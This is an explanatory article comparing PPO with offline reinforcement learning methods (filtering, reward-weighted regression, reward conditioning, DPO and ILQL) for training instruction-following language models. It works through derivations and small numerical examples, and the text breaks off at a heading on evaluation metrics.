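# Evaluating offline reinforcement learning methods for instruction-following language models

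## What is being compared, and on what task?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering requests. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, which means responding usefully to requests in ordinary language. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a model of people's preferences.

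The training can be online or offline. An online method has the model generate new responses throughout training and scores them. The best-known example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). An offline method uses a fixed set of responses that were collected and scored or ranked before training began. Researchers have compared PPO with four offline methods: filtering, which trains the model to imitate only high-scoring responses; reward-weighted regression (RWR), which trains it to imitate all of them but gives more weight to those with high scores; reward conditioning, which puts the score in the prompt; and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on ranked pairs.

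### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation due the next day. One response tells the user to run through the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run, and advises picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Both responses follow the instruction. Most people would probably prefer the second, but some would prefer the first, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a rule that picks the better reply to every such request.

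In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Classification and question answering, which are easier to mark right or wrong, made up about 18%. A program can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but for most instructions the only available standard is somebody's judgement that one response is better than another.

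### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, whose three-stage pipeline became the template for RLHF. Current pipelines have more stages and use far more data, but the original three stages are still recognisable.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It is easy to see why a pretrained model needs this. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the name and then ran on into unrelated fragments of web text. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. Training raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the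 policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the responses came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

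A reward model turns these pairs into a score for any response. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a single underlying strength $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

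$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning until someone sets a zero point, which Ouyang and colleagues did by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

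The Bradley-Terry assumption, made for convenience, allows for noise in people's choices but gives each response a single strength for all users, so it averages the preferences of those who want bluntness and those who want warmth. In a test that held out groups of labellers, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, but the models still got more than a quarter of individual comparisons wrong.

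### The objective, and the policy that maximises it

The third stage optimises the policy against the reward model. Simply maximising the score would be risky, since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy can find responses that score well without being good. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

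$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

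This objective has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Put both terms under one average, divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign, so that for each prompt the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which then reads $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That quantity is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all responses, and define

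$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The expression to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

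To see what $\beta$ does, suppose that the two replies about the presentation were the only possible ones. Suppose also that the reference model gave the blunt reply 60% of the time and the warm one 40%, and that the warm reply scored one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the warm reply 64% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, it does so 42% of the time, barely more than the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

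In the formula, any response that has zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*).

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens. Training methods therefore have to approach $\pi^*$ indirectly. PPO does so by sampling. The offline methods are designed to reach high reward in other ways, and some of their losses contain no explicit KL term.

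### One step of PPO

PPO is older than its use on language models. A single step of it, in the order that NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* sets out for its training software, goes roughly as follows when a reward model supplies the score:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each complete response a score. In InstructGPT's version, each token also incurs a KL penalty if the policy gave it a higher probability than the reference model did.
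3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
4. The software computes the policy's probability for each token and then an advantage, which is the amount by which the outcome beat the value model's prediction. If the prediction was 1.0 and the reward from that point came to 1.5, the advantage is 0.5.
5. The value model trains on the observed rewards, to predict better next time.
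6. The policy trains to make tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so, in limited steps.

The limit in the last step is PPO's distinguishing feature. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and $A_t$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

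A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If a token had a 10% probability and turned out well, the objective increases as its probability rises to 12%, then stays flat. If the token turned out badly, the objective increases as its probability falls to 8%, then stays flat. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, says clipping "removes the incentive" for larger changes, but updates for other tokens can still move the probability further. If an earlier update moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the objective leaves the correction unclipped.

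PPO limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays fixed for the whole run.

In the chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, from the current web edition of the book, Lambert counts four models in this set-up: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. All four can be large language models, but only the policy and the value model change during training. Several newer online methods drop the value model. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common in training models to reason, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

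### One decision or many

Reinforcement learning developed around problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where each action changes the situation for the next one. Responding to a single prompt only partly fits this pattern. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. The model receives a prompt and gives a response, the reward model returns one number, and the episode ends. The response does not affect which prompt comes next. At this level, the model makes one decision per episode, the choice of a whole response.

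At the token level, a response consists of hundreds of actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. This is compatible with treating the whole response as one action, since the probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities. PPO combines the two descriptions, using one reward for the whole response and a value model that spreads credit over the tokens. DPO's loss compares whole responses.

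The token view shows why a fixed dataset can be a problem even for a one-step task. If a policy had an independent 1% chance at each token of departing from anything resembling the training responses, about 87% of its 200-token answers would contain at least one departure. After a departure, the model is continuing a kind of text it has had no feedback on.

### Offline is not the same as off-policy

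Papers on language models often use "offline" and "off-policy" interchangeably, but the older literature distinguishes them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call a method offline if its dataset is fixed before training. An off-policy method learns from data that a different policy produced, and may keep collecting more. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction, classifying training as offline or online by whether new data arrives during training, and as on-policy or off-policy by whether the current model generated the data.

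| | Fixed dataset (offline) | New responses during training (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's own responses (on-policy) | Only at the start, if the starting model generated the dataset | PPO with one update per fresh batch |
| Responses from elsewhere (off-policy) | DPO on pairs that other models wrote | Reuse of responses from earlier versions of the policy |

Lambert notes that most "on-policy" training is slightly off-policy in practice. It uses responses from a recent version of the model, because keeping generation exactly in step with training slows everything down. PPO still works in this setting because the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the difference. Other methods are off-policy by design. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports one that reuses earlier samples and equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation.

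Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the offline/online distinction as a scale. Every $s$ updates, they copy the trained weights into the model that generates responses. Training is fully online if they copy at every update ($s = 1$) and offline if they never copy after the start ($s = \infty$). They also tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100.

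*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a paper on code models, blurs the distinction between offline and on-policy training in a more debatable way. It argues that training on a fixed set of human-written programs is "effectively on-policy" because the model originally learned from human-written text and so remains close to it. The paper assumes this closeness and limits its claim to samples for which the assumption holds. However, a model can give human-written programs a reasonable probability and still make mistakes that no human-written program contains.

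### Why go offline, and what it costs

The case for offline methods was largely practical. In the NVIDIA paper *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) say that PPO is unstable and sensitive to the random seed, learning rate, batch size and KL penalty, and that bad settings can make the policy collapse. PPO also uses four large models. When they do not fit on one machine, they have to run on separate machines and exchange data throughout training, and two of them must switch between generating predictions and learning. The three offline methods they tested use a loss much like that of SFT and need far less compute. Generation has since become a heavier burden on online training, because reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer and, in synchronised systems, the slowest response holds up the rest.

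Fixed data can also contain useful answers that the model would not yet produce. Zhao and colleagues argue in favour of off-policy learning generally that a good answer from an expert or a stronger model can introduce a behaviour the model's own samples would rarely include.

Unlike online training, offline training gives the model no feedback on its new mistakes. Suppose training on warm replies leads a policy to open every answer with three sentences of sympathy, even when the user asks for a train timetable. If the dataset has no such response, nothing in it marks the habit as bad. An online method would sample the answer, score it, and make it less likely if the score was low. Levine and colleagues call the underlying difficulty distributional shift, where the policy encounters situations its training data did not cover, and they treat it as one of the central challenges of offline reinforcement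 learning.

The online advantage is limited, though, because ordinary PPO generates new responses but scores them with a reward model trained on human preferences collected earlier. Xu and colleagues warn that the reward model may mistakenly give high scores to responses unlike any in its training data, in which case PPO will reinforce the mistake. The KL penalty limits this effect. A more direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to a small extent, but this adds labelling costs.

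## How does each offline method turn scored responses into a trained model?

To compare the methods, suppose a dataset contains four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, in equal numbers, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The reference model gives each response a probability of 25%, so its expected reward is 0.5. A method's ideal solution is the distribution that would minimise its loss with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. The symbol $\mu(y \mid x)$ denotes the share of the dataset's responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, which here is 25% for all four.

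### Filtering

Filtering imitates the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold $t$ and ignores the rest. Hu and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases} -\log \pi(y \mid x) & \text{if } r(x,y) > t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A response that passes has the same gradient as in SFT, which raises the probability of every token, while a response that fails has a gradient of zero. Failing responses still become less likely, because probabilities sum to one and the passing responses become more likely. The ideal solution is the dataset's distribution restricted to the responses that pass. With a threshold of 0, A and B each have a probability of 50%, which gives an expected reward of 1.5 and a KL divergence from the reference model of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

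Filtering gives the model no training signal to favor A over B, although A scores one point higher. A threshold of 1.5 would fix this in the example, but on real data a higher threshold leaves fewer responses to train on.

Using a single threshold for all prompts is also a problem because a reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. A hard coding question is excluded from training if every response to it scores below the threshold, and if every response to a greeting passes, the model imitates even the worst one. Hu and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the whole dataset and kept the responses that scored above 0, the overall average. Keeping the best response to each prompt would avoid the problem.

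### Reward-weighted regression

RWR keeps every response and multiplies its SFT loss by a weight that grows with the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = -\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The gradient points in the same direction as in SFT, towards making the response more likely, and only its size depends on the reward. To find the ideal solution, average the loss over the responses to one prompt, which gives $-\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Dividing the products $\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by their sum turns them into a probability distribution, and the loss becomes a constant times the cross-entropy between that distribution and the policy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the ideal policy is

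$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference model generated the dataset, then $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and this equals $\pi^*$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective used in PPO.

With $\beta = 1$, the weights for A, B, C and D are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and the ideal probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The expected reward is 1.49, almost the same as with filtering, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.44, less than two thirds of filtering's. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.69 would raise the divergence to 0.69, the same as filtering's, and the expected reward to 1.70, the highest any policy can reach at that divergence.

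The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how much more the best responses count than the worst. Hu and colleagues used $\beta = 5$ with rewards that mostly lay between −2.5 and 2.5. At those limits the weights are 0.61 and 1.65, so one of the best responses counted less than three times as much as one of the worst. In the four-response example, $\beta = 5$ gives probabilities of 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%, which is close to imitating all four equally.

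With a small $\beta$, by contrast, a few responses dominate training. If the rescaled rewards were normally distributed, the weighted dataset would be about as informative as an unweighted dataset $e^{-1/\beta^2}$ times its size. The roughly 100,000 responses in Hu and colleagues' dataset would then be equivalent to about 96,000 unweighted responses at $\beta = 5$, 37,000 at $\beta = 1$ and 1,800 at $\beta = 0.5$.

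RWR comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, trained simulated robot arms to find the motor commands that would move the hand along a chosen path. They extended a framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that treats rewards as probabilities. This requires positive rewards, so they used an exponential, which makes any reward positive. (The paper prints the weight as $\tau e^{-\tau r}$, which falls as $r$ rises, so $r$ has to be read there as a cost.) Their algorithm alternated between computing a normalised weight for each action the arm had tried and fitting the policy to those actions by weighted regression. It also adjusted $\tau$ during training, which made learning about four times as fast in a one-dimensional test case.

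Peters and Schaal's method was online because, after some initial practice on random movements, the arm in their experiments kept trying new actions with its current policy. Repeating the weighting on fresh samples compounds its effect. In the four-response example, a second round at $\beta = 1$ would raise A from 64% to 86%. The offline version for language models weights one fixed dataset once.

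### Reward conditioning

Reward conditioning also trains on every response, but it puts the reward in the prompt instead of in the loss. Hu and colleagues inserted a marker and a number with one decimal place just before the response. Writing $R$ for that number, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, R, y_{<t}).$$

Good and bad responses contribute the same kind of gradient, with the same weight. The model learns to produce D when the prompt contains −1 and A when it contains 2. After training, the user always supplies a high number. Ideally, one network in effect learns a separate filtered policy for each score, matching the dataset's distribution among responses with exactly that reward. Conditioning on 2 gives A a probability of 100%, for an expected reward of 2 and a KL divergence of $\log 4$, or 1.39.

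*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version of this idea for games and simulated robots. The method trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences that repeat three items: the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. The loss covers only the actions. When the trained model is used, the user sets a target for the total reward, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. For example, a target of 10 points becomes 7 after the model scores 3. If a language model receives a single reward at the end of its response, there is nothing to subtract while it writes, so the target stays in the prompt unchanged.

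Since the ideal solution amounts to filtering, Chen and colleagues checked whether their model, the Decision Transformer, did more than imitate a good subset of the data. They trained ordinary imitation models on the top 10%, 25% and 40% of the data and on all of it. The Decision Transformer was competitive with the best of these on most tasks. It also avoids the need to test each percentage in the environment to find the best one for imitation.

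Trouble starts when the requested reward lies outside the data. The ideal conditional distribution follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\mu(y \mid x, R) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,P(R \mid x, y)}{P(R \mid x)}.$$

If someone requests a reward of 3 in the four-response example, the numerator is zero for every response and so is the denominator, so any behaviour would fit the training data equally well. The model's output then depends on how the network generalises from the rewards in the training data. If higher rewards went with fuller and clearer answers, the network may continue that trend and a request for 3 might produce a better answer, but the training loss doesn't measure whether this happens.

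Hu and colleagues relied on this kind of extrapolation. They requested a reward of 5.0, five standard deviations above the mean, because it worked better than staying within the usual range. When they asked how to improve time management skills and requested a reward of 5.0, the model produced a numbered list of advice. At 0.00, it asked about what the user needed to do. At −5.00, also outside the usual range, it produced a garbled request for Python code about differential equations.

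Extrapolation can also occur when the requested reward is moderate, because the range of rewards differs between prompts. A requested reward of 2 is ordinary overall but out of range for a prompt whose best response scored 1. Chen and colleagues avoided this in a toy problem, where they found shortest paths through a graph using a model trained only on random walks. At each node, the model generated the largest return possible from there, then an action to match that return.

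Conditioning can give uneven results, as tests on simulated robots show. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports scores on a scale where 100 matches an expert. On data from the early part of a training run, one conditioned method scored 87.7 for a hopping robot and −0.4 for a running one. Weighting towards high-return data and adding a penalty for straying from the data raised the running robot's score to 40.4, about the same as the 40.6 from filtering.

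### DPO

DPO does not need scores. It trains on preference pairs, and its loss comes from the formula for $\pi^*$. That formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

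This still contains $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, expressed through the optimal policy alone:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

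Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and making the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the score replaced by $\hat r$, the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one of this form.

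The gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c))$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the $\sigma$ factor is 0.5. The factor is 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 when it is two points lower. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

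To apply DPO to the example, suppose judges compare the four responses many times and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A then beats B 73% of the time and D 95% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the loss for A against B is lowest when A is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as B. The same ratio holds between B and C and between C and D, so the probabilities must be 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, the same as for RWR.

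This depends on having enough comparisons of the right kind. If the judges only compared A with B and C with D, the loss would determine the ratio of probabilities within each pair but not how much probability each pair gets. For the same ratios, a policy that gave A and B a combined 99% of the probability would have the same loss as one that gave them 1%. The loss also doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses that appear in no pair, so DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response and shift it to text that nobody has judged.

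Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the data look as though one response always wins. If A beat B every time, the loss at $\beta = 1$ would fall from 0.095 when A is ten times as likely as B to 0.010 when A is a hundred times as likely, and it would keep falling as B's probability approached zero. The penalty for moving away from the reference model then no longer sets a stopping point, so the outcome depends on when training ends and how the network generalises across prompts.

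The loss also needs a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that generated the pairs when it was available. Otherwise, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses to bring the reference closer to the data.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. ILQL applies standard fine-tuning to a language model on the dataset, then freezes it. A second network learns to predict rewards, and its predictions adjust the frozen model's token probabilities during generation.

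The second network has two kinds of output, or heads. For the text so far, $h$, and a candidate next token, $a$, the Q head estimates the total future reward if the model writes that token. The V head estimates the future reward from $h$ before the choice of token. With $\pi_0$ for the frozen model, the adjusted probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))\big).$$

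This has the same form as $\pi^*$, applied to one token at a time, except that here a larger $\beta$ means a stronger push towards reward. At $\beta = 1$, an estimated advantage of one point multiplies a token's weight by 2.7.

The V head learns to estimate a value near the best outcome in the data instead of the average. Its loss is a squared error that penalises low guesses more than high ones. At a setting of 0.9, a low guess is penalised nine times as heavily as a high guess that is off by the same amount. Snell and colleagues illustrate the purpose with film reviews, where most texts that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative but the very best ones also begin that way. Suppose "The movie was" always leads to a reward of 1, while "The movie wasn't" leads to −1 nine times in ten and to 2 once. A value model that learned averages would put the second opening at −0.7 and steer generation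 away from it, while one that learned near-maximum values would put it close to 2.

Near-maximum estimates are risky for tokens that rarely or never occur in the data, because a wrong estimate can be high by accident. ILQL therefore adds a loss that lowers the Q values of tokens absent from the data. Snell and colleagues also tried turning the values into a policy by weighted regression, as RWR does, but found it somewhat unstable, probably because the weights made the gradients vary too much. Their alternative needs both the value network and the language model during generation. *Q-SFT*, a method from 2025, recasts Q-learning as a modified form of SFT in which token probabilities translate directly into Q values.

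### When the ideal solutions coincide

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Filtering above 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| RWR, DPO or PPO, $\beta = 1$ | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 1.49 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Conditioning on 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.61 |

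Conditioning has the highest expected reward in the example, but it also moves about three times as far from the reference model as RWR. The other methods could reach the same point with a smaller $\beta$, since $\pi^*$ puts almost all its probability on A as $\beta$ approaches zero. Comparing expected rewards alone would therefore partly measure how strongly each developer chose to optimise.

PPO belongs in the same row as RWR and DPO because $\pi^*$ maximises its objective. All three have $\pi^*$ as their ideal solution if they use the same $\beta$ and the same underlying rewards, if the reference model generated RWR's data, and if DPO's pairs connect all the responses and have Bradley-Terry labels. When one of them beats another in a study, the cause must be a condition that doesn't hold or the optimisation. Real datasets are finite and cover some responses poorly, reward models make errors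 that DPO's labels may not contain, and training stops before reaching the optimum.

RWR is the most sensitive to the mix of responses in the dataset. If D made up 70% of the data and the other three responses 10% each, RWR at $\beta = 1$ would produce D 19% of the time instead of 3%, because its solution reweights the response frequencies in the data. DPO with a uniform reference model would still reach 3%, given enough comparisons. So would PPO, which takes only the prompts from the dataset and generates its own responses.

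Two methods that do equally well on the training prompts may still differ on new ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a shallow model, that both SFT and reinforcement learning reach high accuracy on problems that the training set covers. For reinforcement learning, the guarantee also extends to any new mixture of problem types. The proof uses a simplified form of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so it does not show how PPO would compare with a particular offline method.

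### What happens to the bad responses

The methods differ most in how they use responses that scored badly. Filtering discards them, so the model learns nothing from C and D, including which is worse. Reward conditioning trains the model to imitate them in full under a low reward label. This lets the model learn from their grammar and facts while associating their faults with a label that won't be used to request responses. DPO trains the model to make low-scoring responses less likely relative to the preferred ones.

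RWR imitates low-reward responses weakly, but a low weight doesn't always make them unlikely. In the example, D's probability falls from 25% to 3% only because A, B and C compete with it and have larger weights. If D were the only response to its prompt, the ideal model would produce D every time, however low its reward. The low weight would only make that prompt count for less than others. Many instruction datasets have one or two responses per prompt. Hu and colleagues drew their training responses partly from such data and partly from preference pairs, including the rejected responses.

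Giving bad responses a negative weight trains the model to make them less likely, but repeated updates can ruin the model because $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ has no lower limit. The objective keeps improving as the probability of a negatively weighted response falls from one in a thousand to one in a million and beyond. DPO slows this process because its weighting shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the negative examples also solves the problem, since the objective then has an upper limit. However, the policy then stays closer to the data, so it can improve less before someone has to sample new responses.

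### Fine-tuning on selected data as reinforcement learning

Filtering is a form of imitation and also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) described all of reinforcement learning in similar terms, and several papers since 2025 have worked out the connection for language models.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give a short derivation. Suppose the reference model generated the data, and let the reward be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The policy's expected reward is then its chance of passing, which an average over the reference model's responses can express:

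$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the responses that passed, so fine-tuning on them raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If rewards can be any positive number instead of 0 or 1, the same steps lead to reward-weighted regression.

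The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model, and it loosens as the two diverge. For a ratio of 2, the inequality gives a lower bound of 1.69, and for a ratio of 10, it gives 3.30. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows the same pattern in the gradients. If the current model generated the responses, an SFT step on the valid ones equals, up to a positive factor, a step of REINFORCE, the simplest method for raising expected reward by sampling. On a fixed dataset, this holds only at the first step, and only if the starting model generated the data.

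Qin and Springenberg use a game with two levers to show how the gap hurts performance. Pulling the left lever wins half the time, and pulling the right lever always wins. Someone pulls them equally often and keeps only the winning attempts, two thirds of which used the right lever. A model that imitates these attempts pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, whereas always pulling the right lever would win every game. Filtering removed the failures, which were the evidence that the left lever is unreliable. The same can happen when a single noisy human judgement decides which responses to keep, because a poor response that got a lucky rating looks like a good one.

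Their remedy is to weight each successful response by how much more likely it is under a recent copy of the policy than under the reference model. As the policy comes to prefer the right lever, right pulls gain weight, until the policy pulls only that lever. The weights risk reinforcing whatever the policy already prefers, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. They tested the method by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions. The tuned model solved 66.7% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, against 56.7% for a model trained with plain SFT, a difference of three problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the method as a baseline and found that it behaved much like the paper's own clipped variant of SFT but performed worse in the end.

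Another line of work changes the weights to keep unlikely demonstrations from counting too much. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own samples, in which only the demonstrated response has any reward. That reward is $1/\pi(y \mid x)$, so a demonstration with a very low probability under the model has a very large weight. Dynamic fine-tuning, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced, cancels this by multiplying the loss by the probability, so tokens that already have a high probability count for more and unlikely ones count for less.

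Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that dynamic fine-tuning helps in some subjects and hurts in others. With 10,000 training examples in mathematics, average accuracy on five tests was 16.7% for SFT and 27.8% for dynamic fine-tuning. With 10,000 medical questions, dynamic fine-tuning reached 29.2%, below both SFT at 33.4% and the base model at 31.4%. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which training concentrates on examples that are already likely and the policy drifts ever further from where it started. When they added a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, accuracy rose to 42.0% in medicine and 28.8% in mathematics. Across three dataset sizes in each subject, the version with the penalty had the best average in five of six cases. This penalty uses the opposite direction of KL from PPO's. It averages over what the base model would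 write, so it mainly discourages the policy from losing abilities the base model already had.

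## Which metrics are used to compare the trained models?

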